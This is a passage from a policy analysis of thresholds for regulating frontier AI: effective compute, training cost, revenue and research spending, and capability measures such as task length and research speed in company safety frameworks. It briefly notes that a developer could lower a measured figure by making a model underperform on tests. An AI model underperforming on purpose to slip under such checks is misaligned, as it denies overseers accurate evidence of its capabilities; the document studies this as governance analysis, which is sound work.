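| Physical operations | 2.4 × 10^25 | × 3.8 | 7.9 × 10^28 |
| Algorithmic multiplier | 1 | × 1.84 | 39 |
| Effective operations | 2.4 × 10^25 | × 7.1 | 3.1 × 10^30 |

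The full model also caps spending as a share of world output, which would lower the last figure by about a tenth. Epoch AI ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from their ranges. In its published results, transformative AI arrives by 2030 in 57% of the runs and by 2050 in 85%. It arrives by 2025 in the earliest tenth of the runs, and after 2084 or not at all in the last tenth. Epoch AI presents this as an extrapolation of trends, not as its considered view.

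Epoch AI revised some of these inputs within months. In July 2023, it replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with the estimate from computer vision, and in October it widened the range from 0.21–0.65 to 0.244–0.775 orders of magnitude a year. The larger October revision raised assumed spending growth from 34%–91% to 146%–246% a year, because Epoch AI switched from the trend for the very largest runs to the trend for all significant runs. With the midpoint of the old growth range for spending, 2029 spending would be $1.1 billion instead of $41 billion, and effective operations would be 8.6 × 10^28, lower by a factor of 36. The appendix with the model's equations still contains the old spending figures.

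That appendix also counts algorithmic progress from 2022, although the requirement is stated in terms of 2023 algorithms. At the rate in the table, the extra year almost doubles the effective operations. This hardly matters in a forecast with such wide ranges, but in a law, a one-year mismatch in the reference date would move the threshold by the same factor.

### Tests at every fourfold rise

AI companies adopted effective compute to decide when to test their models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic committed to checking for dangerous capabilities every time effective compute rose fourfold, including during training. It also committed to testing every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute needed to train a model without any improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning techniques,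 and proposed tracking it through measures such as loss on a test set.

The fourfold interval came with a sixfold safety buffer. Serious tests take time and developers train models in steps, so a model could pass a danger level before anyone noticed. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give an early warning. If a capability becomes dangerous at 6 × 10^26 effective operations, the tests should give a warning from 10^26 onwards. In the worst case, the company tests a model just below 10^26, sees nothing, and tests again just below 4 × 10^26. The second test gives the warning, and training can still grow by half before it reaches the danger level. If the company did not yet have the safeguards for the next level, it would pause.

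The interval requires only a curve relating compute to performance in general, but the buffer also requires someone to predict how much more compute separates a score on today's test from the ability to help build a weapon. In an October 2024 review, included in the update log for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain around the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale.

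In the version of the policy it published that month, Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts from its staff. It also lengthened the calendar interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger but applied it to automated tests in risk-relevant areas. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science. Anthropic called this an open research question and warned that it might replace the metric. If a model in training reached at least the effective compute of one that already needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

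Fine-tuning no longer counted towards the fourfold rise. Anthropic measured it in calendar time, with full tests due after six months of accumulated improvements, because it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely. This left unmeasured the part of progress that a raw count misses most. If a post-training method can match a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, as the estimates cited by Heim and Koessler suggest, a single new method could exceed the fourfold interval in a few weeks without setting off either trigger. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a full assessment at any time.

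*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, quotes rough estimates that Anthropic published for 2018 to 2024: compute for frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and post-training another threefold. Multiplied together, these give 35-fold growth a year. The threefold figure was an informal estimate, and the commentary suggests it may be too high. Without it, growth is about 12-fold a year, and effective compute would rise fourfold in just under seven months. The two triggers would then have been reached at nearly the same time, and the compute trigger would have added protection mainly when pre-training moved faster than usual.

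Another objection in the commentary is that nobody observes effective compute directly. Companies infer it from benchmarks, and their estimates are noisy. The noise is tolerable when deciding when to run the next round of tests, since a 30% error shifts a test by only a month or two. It would be much harder to accept if a fine or a ban depended on the estimate.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, no longer includes the trigger. Under this version, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but it attaches no number to that phrase. Effective compute appears only in a footnote on what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed. In the footnote's example, threefold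 growth in compute and threefold better algorithms make a ninefold "effective scaleup".

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI chose a shorter interval in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), promising to repeat its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. It also used a compute-equivalent gain to describe a capability. One of its examples of fully autonomous AI research was a model that could find and confirm a twofold improvement in compute efficiency by itself. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

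The three companies picked intervals of two, four and six for much the same purpose. The right interval depends on how quickly dangerous abilities emerge and how early the tests can detect them, not on the metric itself. Anthropic's experience with its buffer suggests that companies could only guess at both.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties the company's tests to releases, with further tests during development. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning could now produce new capabilities with less training than before, so it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. This is a practical argument against scheduling tests by pre-training alone. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says the document contains almost nothing about the tests themselves, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell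 whether the new schedule is stricter.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, explains that the company's own safety thresholds, set out in its Preparedness Framework, do not depend on specific legal compute thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

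### Obstacles to a legal threshold

Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute is a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but they advise regulators against using it as a first filter, partly because there is no agreed measure of performance. A company can choose a measure that suits its own products and change it when it stops working, but a regulator has to apply the same measure to every developer. A developer with a model near the threshold would have good reason to argue for a different measure.

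Another problem is that a model's performance is known only after training. Developers can partly get around this by using small experiments to estimate the gain, then multiplying it by the compute they plan to use. Anthropic promised in 2023 to forecast each model's capabilities before training it. But the forecast depends on the developer's own experiments, so a regulator who wants to secure a model during training would have to trust the developer.

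Heim and Koessler's remaining objection is that outsiders would struggle to verify the figure. A cloud provider that can confirm the raw count still can't see how good the customer's algorithms are. An inspector would need the finished model, the test data and the reference curve. As with any benchmark, the developer could also lower the figure by making the model do badly on the test.

Heim and Koessler hope the field will settle on a standard basket of benchmarks for measuring effective compute, much as a basket of goods is used to measure inflation. A public body could train the small reference models itself, publish the curve and run the tests. That would resolve the disagreement over measures and make verification easier, but the effective compute figure would still be available only after training.

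The basket would also need maintenance. Just as statistical agencies replace goods that people no longer buy, a public body would have to replace benchmarks on which every new model scores close to 100%, or whose answers have leaked into training data. It would also have to decide how much weight each benchmark gets. A model might be far ahead in programming but ordinary in biology, so a single average could put it below a threshold that it would easily cross on programming alone. Separate baskets for each kind of danger would avoid this, but they would require the regulator to run most of the capability tests that the threshold was supposed to trigger.

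## Thresholds in money and developer size

Unlike a threshold in effective compute, a threshold in money exempts developers with small budgets, however much capability those budgets come to buy. American lawmakers have tried two versions, one based on the cost of training a model and the other on the developer's yearly revenue. A third, based on yearly research spending, has so far only been proposed.

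### The case for money

A company that can spend $100 million on one training run can pay for a safety team, outside auditors and lawyers. A university group that trains a model with the same number of operations ten years later, for a small fraction of the price, probably can't. A compute threshold puts the same duties on both, while a threshold on training cost exempts the university group.

Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, relied on this argument. They assured startups on their campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that the bill would cover only a very small set of developers, those whose models cost more than $100 million. In 2025, a California Assembly committee gave much the same reason for adding a revenue test to a later bill, SB 53: to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

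Exempting small developers also helps the regulator. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten American firms that build the most advanced systems. Few officials understand the technology, and they would achieve less if they had to supervise hundreds of companies.

A dollar threshold also adjusts to cheaper hardware without a new law. With a compute threshold, a legislature would have to raise the number repeatedly to keep the burden on the same class of developers.

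For several years, spending was also a fair guide to capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when progress came mainly from larger training runs, regulators could track the leading companies through their purchases of chips and energy, and could roughly predict what a new model would be able to do. Both advantages depend on scale remaining the main source of progress.

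### Training cost

An early version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with 10^26 operations, and any model expected to be about as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The second test was a rough form of effective compute with 2024 as the reference year. The bill's sponsors then dropped that test and required a covered model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, considered this a severe weakening. A developer with efficient methods could have avoided the new version by staying below either number, even with a model that the old version might have covered.

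The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) based the cost of computation on average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, as reasonably assessed by the developer. From 2026, the state would have raised the $100 million threshold each year in line with California's consumer price index. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation count but, as Inside Global Tech points out, not the dollar figure.

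That restriction would have mattered more each year. Epoch AI's figure for 2023, 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, puts the cost of 10^26 operations at $250 million, so at first the $100 million test would have exempted no model above the operation count. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations each year, the cost falls to $100 million after about three and a half years, after which the dollar test determines who is covered. The agency could have lowered the operation count to catch more efficient models, but any that cost less than $100 million would still have been exempt.

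New York's RAISE Act began with a similar test. As passed, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) classed a model as frontier only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. The act calculated those costs from published US cloud computing prices, counted only the final training run, and did not adjust the $100 million for inflation.

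The act imposed duties on "large developers", those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training such models. For most companies the spending condition added nothing, since one ordinary frontier model already cost that much. It mattered only for models distilled from a frontier model, which the act covered if they cost $5 million or more. A company whose only frontier model was a $6 million distillation would therefore have been exempt.

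### Company revenue

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, drops training cost as a threshold. Some of its duties apply to anyone who trains a model using more than a set number of operations. Most, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, apply only to "large frontier developers", whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares the same owner, so a company can't get below the threshold by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary.

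The $500 million revenue threshold came more from negotiation than from any estimate of risk. It started at $100 million, and a California Assembly analysis lists the increase among several changes made in response to opponents. Another of those changes removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Instead, the technology department advises the legislature each year, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that this advice also covers the definition of a large developer.

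New York then replaced its own test of computing costs with the same revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also makes large developers share the costs of the office that supervises them. From 2028, that office must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. One chamber of the Illinois General Assembly passed a version of SB 315 with the same $500 million test.

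A revenue threshold doesn't require anyone to estimate the price of a chip-hour, because companies already report their revenue for tax and accounting. But revenue is a poor measure of what a company is building. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and no sales avoids the heavier duties, however much it spends on training. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes "large" only in 2028.

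### Yearly research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a test that would cover the well-funded startup. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that it is only an illustration. Legislators could choose a different amount, count only spending on computation, or combine the spending test with a model-based one.

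| Rule | Amount | What counts | Price basis | Aggregation | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $100 million | Computation used to train the model | Average market price of cloud computing at the start of training | One model at a time | Yearly, by California's consumer price index |
| RAISE Act as first passed | $100 million | Final training run | Average published US cloud price at the start of training | One model, then all the developer's frontier models | None |
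| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | $500 million | Gross revenue in the previous calendar year | None needed | Developer and affiliates | None in the definition |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | $1 billion | AI research and development, past or planned year | Not specified | One person or entity | None |

SB 1047 would have adjusted its $100 million training-cost threshold for inflation, but the $500 million revenue test has no such adjustment. At 3% inflation a year, the $100 million would have become $134 million after ten years, which adds a little to the much larger rise in the compute it buys as hardware gets cheaper. The $500 million would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, so the test would cover somewhat smaller companies than its drafters intended.

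### How fast hardware gets cheaper

The usual way to measure price-performance is to divide a chip's peak speed by its launch price and fit a trend across chips from different years. In 2022, Epoch AI did this for 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. It found that price-performance doubled every 2.5 years (32% growth a year) across the whole set and every 2.1 years (39% a year) for chips that researchers used for machine learning, which matches the doubling times quoted earlier. After ten years, a fixed sum buys 16 times as many operations at the lower rate and 27 times as many at the higher one.

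These are trends in peak speed and launch price. A training run achieves only part of the peak speed, and large buyers negotiate their own prices. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act used rental prices, which also depend on electricity, the provider's profit and demand for the chips.

Chip rental prices can rise or fall much faster than the long-run trend. In June 2025, Amazon cut its standard hourly price for servers with Nvidia H100 chips by about 44%. In January 2026, it raised the price of reserved blocks of time on the newer H200 by about 15%, from roughly $4.33 to $4.98 per chip-hour. At those rates, the cost of a run of 22 million chip-hours would have risen from $95 million to $109 million, crossing a $100 million threshold with no change in the model or the computation. When scarcity raises rental prices, a dollar threshold corresponds to fewer operations and so covers more developers.

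Both states fixed the price at the start of training, so a developer would have known whether its model was covered before committing to the run. But neither specified which prices to average. Published prices are mostly list prices, while a customer renting thousands of chips for months usually gets a discount. New York's use of published prices would therefore probably have produced higher cost estimates than California's "market prices", and so covered more models.

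### Purchase price, rent or a share of the purchase price

The choice of cost basis can change the estimated cost of a training run more than several years of hardware progress would. The table shows four estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run, which used 30.84 million chip-hours. They use round numbers for prices and assume a cluster of 16,000 chips, which would have needed about 80 days.

| Basis | Assumption | Cost of the run |
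|---|---|---|
| Buying the chips | $30,000 each | $480 million |
| Renting at a high price | $4 per chip-hour | $123 million |
| Renting at a low price | $2 per chip-hour | $62 million |
| Amortised purchase | 80 days of a four-year working life | $26 million |

The purchase price is 18 times the amortised cost because the company keeps the chips after the run and can use them for other work. Electricity, networking and buildings would increase the amortised cost, but even tripled, it would stay below $100 million. If the chips are rented, the run crosses the threshold at $3.24 per chip-hour.

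The purchase price is a reasonable measure for a threshold meant to identify wealthy developers, since only a rich company can buy 16,000 chips. Applying it to a customer who rents the same chips for 80 days would be unfair. Amortised cost is closest to what the run used up, but it depends on how long the company expects its chips to last. An accountant could reduce the cost by a third by assuming six years instead of four.

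Market rent avoids most of these arguments. A company that owns its chips has to price them as if it had rented them, so it can't lower its figure by choosing a different depreciation schedule or applying an internal discount. Rent is therefore the best of the three for a legal threshold, even though it fluctuates.

### Cheap models and DeepSeek's $6 million

The main weakness of a dollar threshold is that it allows more computation as hardware gets cheaper and doesn't fall as algorithms improve, even though both changes let a cheaper model do more. At the rates used earlier, a dangerous system that starts ten times above a threshold falls below it after 1.7 years if the threshold is in dollars and 2.1 years if it is in operations. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

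The best-known cheap model is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that the final training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800 chips and estimated the cost at $5.58 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators omitted this qualification and compared the figure with American companies' total spending.

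Critics objected to the comparison for different reasons. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper and two colleagues, points out that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of a stronger model, R1, and left the cost of training R1 out of the total. It gives this as an example of how narrow accounting can hide large costs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was not vastly different from that of American labs, because it reportedly owned about 50,000 advanced chips worth around $1 billion.

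The first objection is right in principle, but the missing sum may be small. If R1 needed as much extra training as the closely related R1-Zero, about a fifth of the pre-training computation, that training would add roughly $1 million. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price, V3 would reach $100 million only if the omitted work used about 17 times as much computation as the final run. A company's whole research programme could use that much, but no ordinary definition of one model's cost would include it.

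Amodei's objection concerns a different quantity from the $5.58 million, which estimates what the final run would cost at market rent. His figure is closer to what a company must invest before it can design such a run. A competitor that copies the published method may need little more than $5.58 million. A regulator estimating how widely a capability could spread should therefore use the cost of the final run, even if it badly understates what DeepSeek spent. The company's total spending is the better measure of whether it can afford an audit.

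### Rules for counting costs

Casper and colleagues want regulators to count all the technical costs of developing a system, including preparing data, training teacher models, repeating calculations and pursuing versions that the developer later discards. They argue that the Frontier Model Forum's narrower rules would let developers leave large parts of their work out of the total.

Under one of the two exemptions they would allow, a developer wouldn't have to count the cost of open resources it obtained for free, partly because good records of their production rarely exist. A company could easily cheat by publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as a free resource. Regulators could respond by counting anything the same developer had released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began.

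The other exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Without it, a company near the threshold could avoid regulation by cutting back on safety work. But some work can make a model both safer and more useful, so developers would have to justify each exemption in a form an auditor could check.

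Suppose a developer spends $60 million on the final run, $30 million on discarded training runs, $20 million on a teacher model and $5 million on refusal training. Under the first version of the RAISE Act, only the $60 million final run would have counted, well below the act's threshold. Under the broader rules, the cost is $110 million, which excludes only the refusal training.

Developers would also file an itemised report that describes the purpose of each activity, shows the calculation, and explains any estimates and exemptions. Casper and colleagues accept reasonable estimates because, for example, a company that pays for another firm's model may not know how much computation its queries used. They suggest that regulators review the standards as often as every three or six months.

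They recommend applying the rules to any model that exceeds either a cost threshold or a compute threshold. Human-written text costs more than machine-generated text but requires almost no computation. A developer could switch between them to stay below one threshold, but would find it harder to stay below both. California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act instead required a model to exceed both, which protects small developers better but makes avoidance easier.

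The rules exclude human labour from development costs, yet the argument for separate thresholds relies on the expense of data written by people. A standard would have to specify whether wages paid to a company's own writers count in the same way as money spent on a supplier's dataset. It would also need a rule for basic research that contributes to several models, which Casper and colleagues accept will always be a grey area.

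### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would stop attaching costs to particular models, because regulators would have to decide which costs to count. They ask whether computation should count twice when a run crashes and restarts, and whether to include the cost of a new training technique that didn't work. If one model helps to discover a better design for its successor, someone would also have to decide how much of the first model's cost belongs to the second. Legislators could answer each question, but different states would probably answer differently, and companies would press for whichever answer kept them below the threshold. A threshold based on a company's yearly research spending would put all these costs into one total, so no one would have to divide them among models.

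Total spending is also less sensitive to better algorithms. If a company learns to train the same model for a tenth of the price, it will probably spend the savings on more research or a larger model, and so stay above the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of leading companies to change much more slowly than the models, so legislators would have to revise the threshold less often.

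They think AI developers resemble banks more than drug makers. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory, but it regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. In their view, some of the risks from AI also lie outside any one model. A company might let a spy steal a valuable training method, or run dozens of small models together as a powerful system. Rules for the whole company can address both risks, and a developer could report new capabilities at regular intervals without anyone having to define what counts as a "new" model.

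The sample definition of research spending covers work that is intended to produce, or would foreseeably produce, models with abilities comparable to typical human cognition. A company could describe some of its work as ordinary software development, and an inspector would need to understand the research to dispute that. The definition also doesn't specify whether $1 billion of chips counts in full in the year of purchase or is spread over several years.

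A company might also split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example by using banking law's tests of common control. They expect such a split to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. Their sample wording has no clause on affiliates, but a drafter could take one from SB 53.

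Ball and Ramakrishnan have more difficulty with dangerous models from smaller developers. If a company spending $50 million could train a model that helps people make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold would not cover it. They argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. For everyone else, they admit, "we do not have any very good answer". A second, lower threshold might work while the number of such developers remained manageable, but they doubt that it would for long. Controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They are least hesitant about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models.

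## Capability thresholds in human time, skill and cost

A threshold of $1 billion in yearly research spending would not cover a company that trained a dangerous model for $50 million. A capability threshold could cover it, because such a threshold depends only on what the finished system can do. AI companies usually write capability thresholds in human terms: how long a task would take a skilled person, which experts a group would no longer need, or how much faster research would go.

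### The case for ignoring inputs

A capability threshold avoids the need to guess how much ability a given number of operations or dollars will produce, which changes every year. A model that can stand in for a rare weapons specialist is equally dangerous whether its training took 10^23 operations or 10^26, and whether the developer trained it from scratch, distilled it from a larger model or fine-tuned someone else's. A regulator using a capability threshold doesn't need to estimate algorithmic progress, choose a price for a chip-hour or decide whether to count the compute used to train a teacher model.

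Thresholds based on human effort also measure something close to what has protected people so far, which is the scarcity of expertise. Very few people can design a new biological weapon, and a threshold defined by their expertise marks the point at which that scarcity stops protecting people. OpenAI uses similar reasoning to decide which capabilities to track. One of its criteria is that the harm must be new, meaning that the same kind of actor could not have caused it at that scale or for that cost with older tools, such as those of 2021.

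At least one model has already reached a capability threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had neared the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classed it as its first model at that level. The definition does not depend on how a model is trained. A model reaches the level if, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad instruction.

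The main disadvantage is one that effective compute shares: nobody can measure a model's capability before training it.

### Task length

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses human working time as a scale. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025):

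1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long the successful attempts take.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on short tasks towards zero on long ones.
4. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate, usually 50%.

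One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An invented model with H of eight hours and k of 1 would perform like this:

| Human time for the task | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
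| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

This model's time horizon is eight hours, two hours or five minutes, depending on the required success rate. If the slope, k, were 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be eight hours, but the 80% horizon would fall from two hours to 48 minutes.

A threshold in task length therefore needs a success rate, and the right rate depends on the danger. An attacker who can see an exploit fail and try again does well with a 50% rate, since five independent attempts will succeed at least once 97% of the time. A company that wants to hand over a week of research to an AI without checking the work needs a rate far above 80%.

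Anthropic used task length as a checkpoint in the May 2025 version of its policy. A model reached it by independently doing a wide range of advanced software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then start testing for its full research threshold and aim to have stronger security in place or nearly in place. The policy did not specify a success rate for the checkpoint, so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the invented model qualifies, since it completes four in five of the two-hour tasks and half of the eight-hour ones.

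Drafters also have to decide whose time to count. A programmer who maintains a piece of software can often fix it much faster than an equally skilled newcomer. The model has a longer horizon when measured against the newcomer, although it does the same work.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements beyond 16 hours. The formula shows why long horizons are hard to measure with short tasks. With k at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 89% of two-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon succeeds on 94%. On a set of fifty such tasks, doubling the horizon adds only two or three successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

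In June, METR said that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The fitting method also adds some uncertainty, since METR's correction in March reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. For now, nobody could reliably apply a threshold of, say, a 40-hour working week. METR could add longer tasks, but skilled people would first have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes them.

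### Scarce expertise

A second kind of threshold describes the help a model gives someone who wants to cause harm. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has one for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise need to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists.

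Footnotes explain most of the vague words. A "well-resourced" team is, for example, one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes. The small number of specialists might be in the hundreds. "Otherwise" refers to a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

This wording dates from May 2026. Anthropic's April version described a model that could "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and it required harm far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording sets a lower threshold for harm and is easier to test, because evaluators can ask whether a particular team still needs the specialist. But nobody can safely test the whole process, so evaluators have to examine stages such as design, formulation and dissemination separately, then judge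 whether a team could combine them.

For less expert users, OpenAI asks whether a model gives "novices", people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's equivalent threshold concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. In the 2025 version, Anthropic compared what they could achieve with the model and with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise at the start. Version 3.4 keeps this threshold but drops the baseline year and time limit, which makes it less definite than the one for specialists.

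### Speed of research

AI companies also set thresholds for automating their own work, because a model that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. A model reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The evidence for this would be either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

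OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3. In the example, that step is sped up to four weeks, which implies it would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this speedup a lagging indicator, and the lag would be large, because after three months at that speed the company would already have gone through three generations. The research-scientist agent should give an earlier warning, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI has no criterion for telling such an agent apart from models that already outperform people on narrow tasks.

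Anthropic also has two tests in version 3.4. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

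Doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly growth factor. In Anthropic's example, training compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, two normal years of progress fit into one, so the factor becomes 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the factor to 18 would raise the pace by only about a third.

OpenAI's fivefold speed-up is much more demanding than Anthropic's doubling. The table applies Anthropic's ninefold baseline to both. OpenAI measures progress in model generations rather than effective compute, so the last row is only a rough conversion.

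| Pace of progress | Growth in three months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Double (Anthropic) | 3-fold | 81-fold |
| Five times normal (OpenAI) | 16-fold | 59,000-fold |

### Why doubled productivity is not enough

Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress. In its example, half of normal progress comes from larger training runs, which depend on chips and money as well as research. Compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, for a ninefold total gain, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain. If AI doubled only the pace of efficiency gains, efficiency would grow ninefold and compute threefold. The total gain would be 27-fold, or one and a half times the normal pace. Reaching 81-fold without faster compute growth would require a 27-fold improvement in efficiency,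 three times its normal pace.

Even that understates the productivity needed if research has diminishing returns. Returns could diminish because researchers compete for the same chips to run experiments and tend to try the most promising ideas first. For example, if the pace of efficiency gains rose with the square root of research effort, tripling the pace would take nine times the effort. With any diminishing returns, a company could double its researchers' output and remain well below the threshold.

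Anthropic's February 2026 policy did not make this distinction. A model crossed its threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In its update log, Anthropic (2026) explained that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. The April rewording specified the pace of progress.

Besides making that clarification in April, Anthropic added the staff-replacement test and stopped using 2018–2024 as the baseline, though it described the changes as minor.

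| Version | What crosses the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Two years' growth in effective compute within one year | Average pace from early 2018 to early 2024 |
| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of progress into one | Progress in 2018–2024 |
| April 2026 | Doubled pace, or replacing the research staff within a factor of five in cost | Pace expected without significant help from AI |
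| July 2026 | As in April | That expected pace, and also the fastest sustained pace seen without significant help from AI |

In the 2025 version, the threshold depends heavily on how the baseline is measured. Anthropic estimated yearly growth at 35-fold and put doubled progress, or two years of growth in one, at roughly 1,000-fold (35 squared is 1,225). Without the informal threefold allowance for post-training, the baseline is about 12-fold and doubled progress about 140-fold. Because doubling progress squares the baseline, the doubtful factor of three changes the threshold by a factor of nine.

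The July change added a condition. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the best pace that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. For example, tighter chip supplies might slow progress without AI from ninefold a year to threefold. If AI tools bring it back to ninefold, progress is twice as fast as it would have been without them, since 3 × 3 = 9. The April rule, which compared progress only with the expected pace, would count this as doubling even though progress has not accelerated overall. Anthropic decided that such a case should not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. Under the July rule, progress in this example would have to reach 81-fold a year.

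That is sensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. But AI could be doing most of a company's research, and people might be losing track of it, without the pace test being met. The staff-replacement test would apply only once the models could do all of the work.

Anthropic introduced a research threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and reworded it in each of the three 2026 versions in the table. The EU's figure of 10^25 operations did not change over the same period. Anthropic's threshold has needed more revision than the operation count because its meaning repeatedly proved unclear, even though capability thresholds may not go out of date when chips get cheaper.

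### The terms that still move

Human effort also changes in meaning over time as people become more productive with AI, models get cheaper to run, and users learn to get more out of a model after its release. A threshold can account for each of these changes by stating a baseline, a budget and how much effort testers must put in. The companies' thresholds do this unevenly.

| Threshold | Baseline | Budget or cost |
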